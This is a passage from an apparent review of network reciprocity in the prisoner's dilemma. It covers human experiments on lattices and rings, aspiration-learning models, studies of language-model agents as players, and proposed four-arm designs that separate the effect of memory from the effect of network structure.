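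Ku and colleagues note that cooperation also peaks at an intermediate number of neighbors in several earlier models of imitation. In those models, cooperation fails in large neighborhoods because cooperators can no longer form compact clusters. Their own learners produced a similar peak without visible clusters.

Having few neighbors can also help a learner because it has fewer situations to learn about and its actions have more influence on what its neighbors observe and learn. If it plays one neighbor at a time, it also meets each one again sooner, although the calculation above suggests that this matters little for a patient learner. The simulations do not yet show how much each of these effects contributes.

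## Experiments with people and language models on fixed networks

Researchers have also tested network reciprocity on people, who remember what their neighbors did. In the usual experiment, participants play a prisoner's dilemma on a virtual network and choose one action each round to use with all their neighbors. In one condition they keep the same neighbors throughout, and in the other they get new ones before every round. If cooperation is higher with fixed neighbors, either clustering or reciprocity could be the reason.

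### Two large experiments with little cooperation

Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, placed 169 volunteers on a square lattice where each had eight neighbors. Two cooperators earned 7 cents each, a defector earned 10 cents from a cooperator, and all other payoffs were 0. The same people played 47 rounds with fixed neighbors, 60 with reshuffled neighbors and 58 with a new set of fixed neighbors.

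Cooperation started above 50 percent and fell for about 25 rounds. It stayed near 20 percent while neighbors kept changing, rose to 32 percent at the start of the second fixed phase and then fell again. After these early declines, cooperation was about the same in all three phases. The brief recovery suggests that participants tried to build cooperation when they knew they would meet the same neighbors again, although a fresh start may also encourage people to cooperate.

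*Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012) reports a much larger experiment with 1,229 high school students. Of these, 625 played on a square lattice with four neighbors each, and 604 played on a heterogeneous network with 2 to 16 neighbors each. The payoffs were again 7, 10 and 0, this time in experimental currency units. Everyone played 51 rounds with fixed neighbors and then 59 with reshuffled ones.

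On both networks, cooperation quickly fell from about 60 percent to 40 percent and then drifted down to about 30 percent. Models of imitation had predicted much more cooperation, especially on the heterogeneous network. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, report how often the average participant cooperated:

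| Network | Fixed neighbors | Reshuffled neighbors |
|---|---|---|
| Square lattice | 0.368 | 0.292 |
| Heterogeneous | 0.405 | 0.322 |

Cooperation was about 8 percentage points higher with fixed neighbors than with reshuffled ones, but everyone played with fixed neighbors first. The fixed-neighbor averages include the early rounds, when participants were inexperienced and cooperated most. Cooperation was already low when reshuffling began, so the gap may not be due to the fixed network. Both groups played the phases in the same order, so the comparison between the two networks doesn't have this problem. It shows little difference in cooperation.

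Smaller experiments also found little effect. In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, Suri and Watts (2011) had groups of 24 people play a public goods game on five kinds of network, from separate cliques to a random graph. Average contributions did not differ significantly between the kinds of network. In *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) analyzed the choices of 400 people on square lattices, with 15 groups on fixed lattices and 10 on changing ones. They report that cooperation in such experiments is substantially lower than the models had predicted.

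### Moody conditional cooperation

In the 2010 experiment, participants who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again if many of their neighbors had cooperated too. Participants who had just defected were no more likely to cooperate when their neighbors did, and sometimes less likely. Grujić and colleagues call this moody conditional cooperation, because the response depends on the participant's own last action, or "mood".

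Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found the same pattern and fitted straight lines to it. On the lattice, a player's chance of cooperating next is 0.457 + 0.122x after cooperating and 0.350 − 0.149x after defecting, where x is the fraction of neighbors who cooperated. The table gives the values of each line at x = 0 and x = 1.

| Network | Participant's last action | No neighbor cooperated | All neighbors cooperated |
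|---|---|---|---|
| Square lattice | Cooperated | 46% | 58% |
| Square lattice | Defected | 35% | 20% |
| Heterogeneous | Cooperated | 48% | 60% |
| Heterogeneous | Defected | 31% | 28% |

These responses help explain why the network mattered so little. Suppose that cooperators and defectors have equally cooperative neighbors, so that there is no clustering. The level of cooperation x on the lattice then stays constant if

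x = x(0.457 + 0.122x) + (1 − x)(0.350 − 0.149x),

which gives x = 0.37, almost exactly the observed average. The same calculation for the heterogeneous network gives 0.39, slightly below the observed 0.405. This isn't an independent test, because the lines come from the same data, but it does suggest that clustering contributed little. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) had already predicted such a result. In that model, a mix of cooperators, defectors and moody conditional cooperators reaches the same level of cooperation on very different networks as in a well-mixed population.

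The responses were also too weak for reciprocity to make cooperation worthwhile, even though participants met the same neighbors repeatedly. A participant on the lattice with four cooperating neighbors earned 12 more units by defecting than by cooperating (40 versus 28). Each neighbor then saw one fewer cooperator among their own four neighbors. According to the fitted line, this lowered a cooperating neighbor's chance of cooperating again by only about 3 percentage points. Across all four neighbors, the defector could expect to lose about 1 unit in the next round.

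Participants did not seem to copy successful neighbors either, although they could see their neighbors' payoffs. In the 2010 experiment, more than 70 percent of choices were consistent with copying the highest earner nearby, but the figure was about as high when Grujić and colleagues randomly rearranged the participants in the data, so chance could explain it. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found that payoff differences between neighbors did not help predict what a participant would do next.

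People also differed widely. In the first phase of the 2010 experiment, 125 of the 169 participants were conditional cooperators, 41 always or mostly defected, and only 3 always or mostly cooperated. With reshuffled neighbors, the number who always or mostly defected rose to 74. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues saw a similar rise and suggest that some people gave up on conditional cooperation because retaliation no longer worked. Experience probably mattered too, since 69 participants in the 2010 experiment still always or mostly defected when they had fixed neighbors again.

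### Rings on which cooperation lasted

Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, argued that most earlier experiments had found no benefit from a fixed network because they did not satisfy b/c > k. One of them used a benefit-to-cost ratio of 3 and four neighbors, as in the example game on a square lattice.

A generalized version of the rule covers games without a single benefit-to-cost ratio. For payoffs of 7, 10 and 0, it replaces b/c with (7 + 10)/(10 − 7), or about 5.7. The 2010 lattice did not satisfy the rule because each participant had eight neighbors, but cooperation also declined on the 2012 lattice, which had four neighbors per participant and did satisfy it. Rand and colleagues respond that the 2012 experiment ran only once on each network and that high school students may have experimented more than older participants would.

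The paper's own experiments placed participants on a ring, with an equal number of neighbors on each side. After each round, participants saw what every neighbor had done and earned. The first experiment ran in a laboratory with 109 people, in sessions of about eight, and lasted 50 rounds with b/c = 6 and k = 2. Seven sessions kept positions fixed, and six reshuffled everyone before each round. Each person took part in only one condition, so the order of conditions could not affect the comparison. Cooperation stayed high and stable with fixed neighbors but declined with reshuffled ones, and the difference was statistically significant in the second half of the rounds.

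In the second experiment, 1,163 people recruited online played 15 rounds in sessions of about 24. The benefit-to-cost ratio b/c and the number of neighbors k each took the values 2, 4 and 6, giving nine combinations with fixed neighbors. In the second half of the game, cooperation was stable when b/c was greater than k and declined otherwise. Cooperation in the final round was significantly higher when b/c was greater than k, even after accounting for b/c itself, so the number of neighbors mattered too. The three combinations with b/c > k were also run with reshuffled neighbors, and cooperation declined in those versions.

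Assortment followed the same pattern. When b/c was greater than k, cooperators soon had more cooperating neighbors than defectors did, and defectors no longer earned significantly more than cooperators. No significant assortment appeared when b/c was k or less.

### What reshuffling removes

These experiments provide good evidence that fixed neighbors can help people cooperate. They don't show why, because reshuffling breaks up clusters of cooperators and also prevents people from responding to the same neighbors in the next round. (It doesn't prevent repeated meetings entirely. In a session of eight people with two neighbors each, a participant would meet every other person about 14 times in 50 rounds, but usually not in consecutive rounds.)

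Rand and colleagues argue that repetition cannot be the whole explanation, because cooperation declined in the earlier experiments and on the rings where b/c was no greater than k, even though people there also met the same neighbors repeatedly. This does not rule out reciprocity, whose success can also depend on b/c and k when people must treat all their neighbors alike.

A simple case shows how. Suppose each person cooperates with a probability equal to the fraction of neighbors who cooperated in the previous round. Cooperating costs a participant c for each neighbor, or kc in total. It raises each neighbor's chance of cooperating in the next round by 1/k. The participant has k neighbors, so it can expect one more of them to cooperate, which is worth b. Cooperation therefore pays for itself in the next round if b > kc, or

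b/c > k.

This is the same condition as in the model of Ohtsuki and colleagues, but here no one copies a neighbor and the calculation doesn't depend on clusters. The exact match depends on how strongly people are assumed to respond. If they responded half as strongly, the ratio would have to exceed 2k. Counting effects in later rounds would lower the threshold. In either case, reciprocity becomes harder with more neighbors.

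Reciprocity can also produce assortment, so assortment doesn't settle the question either. Two neighbors who respond to each other's cooperation tend to keep cooperating, while someone surrounded by defectors tends to stop. After a few rounds, cooperators will have more cooperating neighbors than defectors do, even if no one has copied anyone.

Another result suggests that participants considered the incentives. Among cooperators whose neighbors had all cooperated, 14.1 percent switched to defection in the next round when b/c was at most k, compared with 5.1 percent when b/c was greater than k. These participants had no defecting neighbor to copy, so imitation alone cannot explain why they switched or why the rate depended on b/c and k. Rand and colleagues treat these switches as experimentation and suggest that people may experiment more when they correctly judge that conditions are bad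 for cooperation.

They also suggest that people may have copied successful neighbors because they could see those neighbors' payoffs. That is possible, but participants in the 2010 and 2012 experiments could also see payoffs and showed no clear sign of copying. Another of their suggestions is that people may keep cooperating, without copying anyone, as long as they don't lose money by it. When b/c is greater than k, a single cooperating neighbor is enough for a cooperator to earn more than zero.

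### Learning from satisfaction

A type of reinforcement learning builds on a similar idea. In aspiration learning, an agent has a probability of cooperating, p, and an aspiration level, which is the payoff it needs to be satisfied. It becomes more likely to repeat its last action if the payoff was above this level and less likely if the payoff was below it. The size of the change depends on

s = tanh[β(payoff − aspiration level)],

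where β sets how sensitive the learner is and the function tanh keeps s between −1 and 1. After a satisfying round of cooperation, for example, p rises by (1 − p)s.

Ezaki, Horita and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin*, placed 100 such learners on a square lattice. Two cooperators earned 3 each, two defectors earned 1 each, and when a defector met a cooperator, the defector earned 5 and the cooperator 0. Each learner observed only its own average payoff per neighbor, not what its neighbors did. In many simulations, the learners' aspiration level was 0.5.

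The table shows a learner's intended probability of cooperating in the next round if it has been equally likely to cooperate or defect and β is 0.4.

| Learner's last action | No neighbor cooperated | All four neighbors cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 40% | 88% |
| Defected | 40% | 3% |

A learner that cooperates is satisfied if enough neighbors cooperate. A learner that defects always earns at least 1, so it is satisfied whatever its neighbors do and becomes more likely to defect again. Across a population, the response after defection is much flatter than in this example, because many learners who have just defected already have a low probability of cooperating. The result resembles moody conditional cooperation, and Ezaki and colleagues found it on the lattice, on random graphs, and in well-mixed groups.

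Learners who see only their own payoffs can produce the moody pattern, so the pattern does not prove that people track their neighbors' actions. Horita, Takezawa and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement learning accounts for moody conditional cooperation behavior*, tested whether reinforcement learning explains the pattern in people playing repeated prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games, and concluded that it does.

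In *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks*, Cimini and Sánchez (2014) gave simulated agents the moody response from the start and let them adjust how strongly they responded. When agents imitated each other, the outcome usually depended on the network, and stable moody responses generally did not emerge. When agents chose the best response to the last round, they all ended up defecting. Only aspiration learning produced stable moody responses similar to those of people. With an aspiration level between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation, about 30 percent of agents cooperated on every network, close to the level in the 2012 experiment.

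Aspiration learning can also explain why fixed neighbors promoted cooperation in some experiments but not in others. In *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity*, Ezaki and Masuda (2017) simulated 100 aspiration learners on rings like those of Rand and colleagues. With two neighbors, the learners cooperated more on a fixed ring than on a reshuffled one when b/c was 6, but not when it was 2. The difference shrank as the number of neighbors grew. Where fixed neighbors helped, assortment also tended to be positive.

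The ratio matters because it affects whether a cooperator earns more than its aspiration level. These simulations used c = 1, and the main comparison also used an aspiration level of 1. With b = 6, a cooperator with one cooperating neighbor out of two earns an average of 6/2 − 1 = 2 and is satisfied. With b = 2, it earns only 2 − 1 = 1 even if both neighbors cooperate. This equals the aspiration level, so its tendency to cooperate never grows stronger. On a fixed ring with b = 6, neighboring cooperators can keep each other satisfied, but reshuffling separates them.

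Ezaki and Masuda call this network reciprocity because cooperators cluster. But the learners do respond to their neighbors' past behavior, because that behavior affects their payoffs. The simulations therefore reproduce both the benefit of fixed neighbors and the assortment, even though the learners don't copy others or use unconditional strategies.

Aspiration learning probably doesn't fully explain human behavior. An aspiration learner responds to its last payoff in the same way whether or not its neighbors are about to change, but in the 2010 experiment, people's response to their neighbors looked very different in the reshuffled phase. Grujić and colleagues concluded that conditional cooperation is a form of direct reciprocity, which is pointless if neighbors change every round. This suggests that people also think about whom they will meet next.

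### Reciprocity with foresight

*Direct Reciprocity and Model-Predictive Strategy Update Explain the Network Reciprocity* (Della Rossa, Dercole and Di Meglio, 2020) adapts the model of Dercole and colleagues, in which agents forecast their own income and choose between defection and reciprocity. In the adapted version, reciprocators play tit-for-tat with each neighbor separately instead of withdrawing from defectors, and each agent looks h rounds ahead.

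Suppose a defector has one neighbor who plays tit-for-tat and k − 1 neighbors who defect, and looks four rounds ahead. If it switches to tit-for-tat, it first cooperates with everyone and loses c to each of the k − 1 defectors. It also loses c to the tit-for-tat player, who is still retaliating for its last defection. The two then take turns cooperating, so over four rounds the agent pays c twice and receives b twice. Continuing to defect would earn nothing, so switching is better if

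2(b − c) > (k − 1)c.

With four neighbors, b/c must exceed 2.5. The table gives the thresholds for other horizons when every agent has the same number of neighbors.

| Rounds ahead (h) | 4 neighbors | 8 neighbors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | never | never |
| 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 5 | 9 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 |

The threshold rises with the number of neighbors, as it did when tit-for-tat spread by copying. It is higher for three rounds than for two because the agent loses c in the extra round without receiving b. With a horizon of two rounds, the condition is again exactly b/c > k, although tit-for-tat can then spread but not take over completely.

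Tit-for-tat can take over when the horizon is at least three rounds. In simulations on irregular networks, it took over more easily when agents had fewer neighbors. Even after it took over, agents cooperated only about half the time, because those who had switched to it at different times kept taking turns exploiting each other. Two more forgiving versions of tit-for-tat avoid this problem.

The model shows that reciprocity and foresight can produce a benefit from sparse networks, but it does not directly represent the experiments above. Its agents can cooperate with one neighbor and defect against another, while the human participants had to choose the same action toward all their neighbors.

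### Language models in place of people

Han, Battu and colleagues (2024), in *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents*, repeated the ring experiments with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, telling the models to pretend to be human. GPT-3.5 cooperated about half the time in the 15-round games, whatever the values of b/c and k. In the 50-round game with b/c = 6 and k = 2, GPT-4 cooperated more with reshuffled neighbors than with fixed ones, the opposite of what people did. These results are mainly of historical interest now because both models are so old.

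Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues used the networks and payoffs of the 2012 experiment. Before each choice, an agent saw its neighbors' actions and payoffs from the previous round, with colors replacing the words "cooperate" and "defect". Nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, behaved very differently on the lattice. For the main comparison, the researchers chose a version of Llama 4 because its overall cooperation level was closest to people's, so this choice ensured some agreement in overall cooperation.

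The chosen model reproduced the early decline in cooperation and the similar outcomes on the two fixed networks. It cooperated 29.1 percent of the time on the fixed lattice and 31.4 percent on the fixed heterogeneous network, both 8 to 9 percentage points below the rates for people. Reshuffling lowered the model's cooperation to 23.8 percent on the lattice but raised it to 36.1 percent on the heterogeneous network, where people had cooperated less after reshuffling.

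The response to neighbors differed much more. On the fixed lattice, the model's chance of cooperating differed from the human figure by an average of 39 percentage points when it had just cooperated and 22 points when it had just defected. After defecting, people were less likely to cooperate when more of their neighbors had cooperated, whereas the model was more likely to.

The agents were also too similar to each other. On the fixed lattice, the standard deviation of individual cooperation rates was 0.069, compared with 0.170 for people. Replacing a fifth of the agents with ones that chose at random reduced the average error after cooperation from 39 to 25 points, so random behavior accounted for only part of the mismatch. Two populations can therefore cooperate at similar rates on the same network even though their members respond to their neighbors very differently.

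## How to separate the effect of memory from the effect of the graph

Reshuffling neighbors, the usual control in the human experiments, disrupts both clustering and reciprocity. With learning agents, it also discards what they have learned about their particular partners. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained pairs of Q-learners to set prices in a simulated market, where keeping prices high is similar to cooperating. On a scale from 0 (competitive prices) to 1 (monopoly prices), the pairs averaged 0.67. Stopping the learning and matching agents from different pairs lowered the average to 0.13. This market had no graph, so the drop could not have come from breaking up clusters.

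### Four arms

A better experiment varies the graph and the memory separately, so it needs four arms. Each of the last two columns gives the prediction for one mechanism acting alone under conditions that favor it.

| Arm | Partners | Agents see past actions and identities | Network reciprocity alone | Direct reciprocity alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph and history | the same neighbors throughout | yes | cooperation | cooperation |
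| Graph only | the same neighbors throughout | no | cooperation | defection |
| History only | random partners, kept for one repeated game | yes | defection | cooperation |
| Neither | new random partners every round | no | defection | defection |

The arms should match in everything else. For example, each of 100 agents could have four partners at a time and choose a separate action for each, with a 90 percent chance after every round that the games continue. When the games end, agents in the history-only arm draw new partners, because agents with four permanent partners each would form a graph. Agents on the graph keep their neighbors but start again with a blank record. Otherwise, neighbors could accumulate thousands of rounds of history, and the arms would differ in memory as well as structure.

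The graph-only arm has to hide both identities and past actions. In a laboratory experiment with groups of four, *Strategic formation of collaborative networks* (2021) prevented direct reciprocity by hiding who had shared with whom. Participants could still show generalized reciprocity by responding to how much they had received overall.

Reward learners do not copy their neighbors, so they should defect in the graph-only arm. A researcher can run imitators in the same arm to show that the setup could have detected network reciprocity. The benefit-to-cost ratio must be high enough to sustain cooperation among imitators that sometimes switch strategies spontaneously. Rand and colleagues calculate that if agents do this 5.1 percent of the time, the minimum ratio rises from 2 to 3.35 with two neighbors and from 4 to 4.99 with four.

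The arm with neither graph nor history measures the cooperation that neither can explain. Q-learners that explore too little can cooperate for a long time in this arm, and language models may cooperate by default. In *The Memory Curse*, by Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), seven language models played a prisoner's dilemma without seeing any history, and their cooperation rates ranged from 3 to 82 percent.

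### Reading the interaction

The interaction between the two factors is how much more history adds on the graph than off it:

(graph and history − graph only) − (history only − neither).

The sign of the value can depend entirely on the chosen benefit-to-cost ratio, so it may not reliably show whether the graph and memory reinforce each other (positive) or interfere (negative). With ten neighbors, an average of two rounds and death-birth updating, Ohtsuki and Nowak's thresholds are 2.79 for tit-for-tat on the graph, 4 for tit-for-tat without the graph and 10 for unconditional cooperators on the graph. For simplicity, this example assumes that everyone cooperates above the threshold and no one does below it.

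| b/c | Graph and history | Graph only | History only | Neither | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | +100 points |
| 5 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| 12 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | −100 points |

The mechanisms are the same in every row. At a ratio of 12, the interaction is negative only because either mechanism alone is enough and cooperation cannot exceed 100 percent. Running each arm at several ratios and comparing the thresholds is therefore better. If the mechanisms really interfered with each other, adding history would lower cooperation on the graph.

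### Responses to a particular neighbor

On a graph, agents can be more likely to cooperate after a neighbor cooperated than after that neighbor defected, even if their strategies are unconditional, because cooperators can cluster together. So neither this difference nor the overall cooperation rate is enough to show how agents respond to each other.

Following the same agent over time avoids this problem, because the behavior of an ALLC or ALLD agent never changes. If agents choose a separate action for each neighbor, a researcher can also compare how an agent treats a neighbor that has just defected with how it treats its other neighbors in the same round. An agent with partner-specific memory should treat only the defector worse.

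A forced defection gives stronger evidence because the researcher decides when it happens. The researcher stops the learning, makes two copies of the population and forces one agent in one copy to defect once against one neighbor. If both copies use the same random numbers, any later difference between them is an effect of that defection.

A response that looks like punishment may not deter defection. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso forced one agent in each of 1,024 pairs to cut its price for one period. The rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, and prices returned to their earlier pattern in 98 percent of pairs, as if the rival had punished the cut and then forgiven it. But the rival's price also fell in 960 pairs when the agent was forced to raise its price. In 914 pairs, play returned to the same pattern from every possible combination of prices.

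The single price cut was unprofitable in 92 percent of pairs. However, the researchers calculated that the best possible plan against each agent's fixed strategy would earn an average of 17.5 percent more than continuing as before. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) is more favorable to the punishment account, reporting reward and punishment in every retained run, with less variation than in earlier work on Q-learning. But its test also forced one agent to undercut its rival, which cannot by itself show whether a better-planned deviation would be profitable.

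In the donation game, two win-stay lose-shift (WSLS) players recover from a forced defection in the same way at any benefit-to-cost ratio, but WSLS deters constant defection only if the ratio is above 2.

Useful controls therefore include forcing cooperation during mutual defection, calculating the most profitable response to each fixed strategy, and testing agents with unfamiliar partners.

### Assortment, degree and update rules

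Ezaki and Masuda found that assortment was about zero for all their learners on reshuffled rings. On a fixed graph, copying and reciprocity can both produce assortment, so we can't tell from assortment which of them caused it.

Measuring strategies as well as actions can help separate the two effects. A researcher can show every agent the same invented histories and record how it responds. Copying makes neighbors' strategies more alike than those of distant agents, but in a population of tit-for-tat players, mistakes can create clusters of cooperation and defection even though everyone has the same strategy.

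To test sensitivity to the number of neighbors, k, each pair should meet equally often at every k. Even then, a threshold that rises with k does not establish network reciprocity. Dercole, Della Rossa and Piccardi (2018), in *Rethinking network reciprocity over social ties*, derive such a threshold for their reciprocators, who withdraw from defectors and copy no one. With an unlimited planning horizon, such an agent keeps cooperating if

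b/c > 1 + (k/m) × P/(1 − P),

where m is its number of cooperating neighbors and P is the long-run chance that a defecting neighbor exploits it in a given round. If P is 0.1 and m is 1, the threshold is 1.44 with four neighbors and 1.89 with eight. Sensitivity to k is more informative in the graph-only arm, where agents have no history with which to reciprocate.

Changing the update rule, for example from death-birth to birth-death, is a more direct test because it affects one-shot games much more than long repeated ones. The review *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* also concludes that a network's effect depends on how individuals update their strategies, and that imitation supports cooperation more than choosing the best response to the current situation.

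A researcher cannot choose an update rule for people or language models, but can hide their neighbors' payoffs so that they cannot copy the highest earner. The researcher can also announce the last round, and cooperation that depends on future reciprocity should fall as that round approaches. Rand and colleagues acknowledge that the length of the game plays no part in the theory behind b/c > k, because its agents copy without planning.

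### How hidden memory leaks in

The graph-only arm works only if agents really lack memory. Removing past actions from the observation may not be enough.

A recurrent neural network carries an internal state from one round to the next, so it can store what a neighbor did even if each observation contains no history. To remove this memory, the researcher has to reset the state before every round, not just before every game.

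Hiding opponents' identities from a sequence model does not remove its memory if the history of play remains in its context window, the text or data it processes before choosing. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained such models in 100-round prisoner's dilemmas, half against other learners and half against simple agents with random memory-one strategies. The learners received no labels identifying their opponents, but they inferred how each one played from the history of the game and learned to cooperate with each other. When the researchers identified each opponent from the start, the learners ended up defecting.

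Learning itself acts as a slower kind of memory. Suppose a Q-learner has no history in its input and values only immediate rewards. In the example game, its estimated values are 2 for cooperation and 1.5 for defection, and its learning rate is 0.1. If its partner defects twice while it cooperates, it earns −1 each time, and its estimate for cooperation falls to 1.7 and then 1.43. That is below its estimate for defection, so it now favors defecting, as if it were retaliating. Such responses also underlie the false cooperation that Banchio and Mantegazza described.

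A player can also use its own payoff to work out how many neighbors cooperated. In the example game, a cooperator with four neighbors earns 3 for each neighbor who cooperates, minus 4 in total, so a payoff of 5 means that exactly three cooperated. Learners like Ezaki and Masuda's, which see only their own payoffs, can therefore still respond to their neighbors.

A researcher can hide payoffs from an agent when it chooses an action, but an agent that learns from reward still needs them to learn. Some memory will therefore remain in the graph-only arm as long as learning continues. The researcher can measure the effect of this remaining memory by forcing a defection in that arm with learning switched on. A fifth arm, with repeated random pairs and no visible history, can measure the same effect without a graph.

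### A test case with language models

Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026), in *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors*, varied the memory of 100 agents moving around a square plane, all controlled by Google's language model Gemini 2.0 Flash. In each of 500 steps, each agent chose where to move and whether to cooperate or defect with everyone within a fixed distance. The payoff from each meeting was that of the example game minus 1, which made mutual defection worse than having no neighbors. Payoffs also shrank with distance.

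The prompt listed both players' actions and the agent's payoff for up to three past encounters with each neighbor. In the main experiment, agents also received random scores on five personality traits. Hishiki and colleagues ran ten trials for each memory length with these scores and three without them.

| Past encounters shown | Cooperation, with personalities | Average neighbors | Cooperation, without personalities | Average neighbors |
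|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.9% | 17.6 | 96.2% | 15.8 |
| 1 | 26.0% | 3.8 | 83.4% | 7.1 |
| 2 | 13.9% | 2.7 | 75.0% | 7.6 |
| 3 | 7.8% | 2.5 | 50.9% | 7.1 |

Agents scattered at random would have about 3.1 neighbors each. Agents with personalities and no recorded history formed large clusters, while agents shown two or three encounters had fewer neighbors than that random baseline.

Adding these records reduced cooperation among Gemini agents in this setting. More memory does not always help, even when it is partner-specific and agents can use it to reciprocate. The size of the drop depended heavily on the agents' personalities. Hishiki and colleagues suggest that agents whose traits made them prone to defect created distrust, which longer memory then spread.

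Even in the condition with no recorded encounters, the prompt showed the agent's own current action and each neighbor's, so agents could respond to the latest round. This condition therefore did not isolate the effect of the graph, and high cooperation in it is not evidence of network reciprocity. Agents could also move, so memory affected both how they acted and whom they met, which makes it harder to compare the conditions.

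The most important missing comparison is a history-only condition, in which Gemini agents would play repeated games with random partners and have no space to move in. Without it, the experiment cannot show whether the records would reduce cooperation in any repeated game or only when agents can move away from each other.

The experiments of Liu and colleagues resemble this arm but use other models. Pairs played up to 500 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, with a 99 percent chance of continuing after each round. Showing one past round raised cooperation to at least 99 percent in all seven models. With 80 rounds of history, five models still cooperated fully, but one fell to 21 percent and another to 85 percent. Across four games, longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of 28 model-game combinations.

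The first round of history had opposite effects in the two studies. Spatial structure is one possible reason, but the models and prompts also differed. Liu and colleagues told their agents to maximize long-term rewards and gave them the chance of another round.

The content of the records may matter more than their length. Hishiki and colleagues found that, in the agents' written explanations, sentences about the past became more negative as memory grew, even in the first 30 steps. They interpret this as a tendency of the model itself. But half the agents started as defectors, so longer records were also more likely to contain a defection. If a partner defects half the time, a record of one encounter has a 50 percent chance of containing a defection, and a record of three has an 88 percent chance.

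Liu and colleagues separated the effect of a history's content from the effect of its length in a trust game. They kept 80 rounds in the prompt but replaced the oldest 78 with invented records of mutual cooperation, which substantially restored cooperation in all five models tested. The same substitution would show whether Gemini agents respond badly to any history or mainly to records of defection. To separate memory's effect on choices from its effect on movement, a researcher could also record who met whom in a run without history, then impose the same meetings on agents that remember three encounters.
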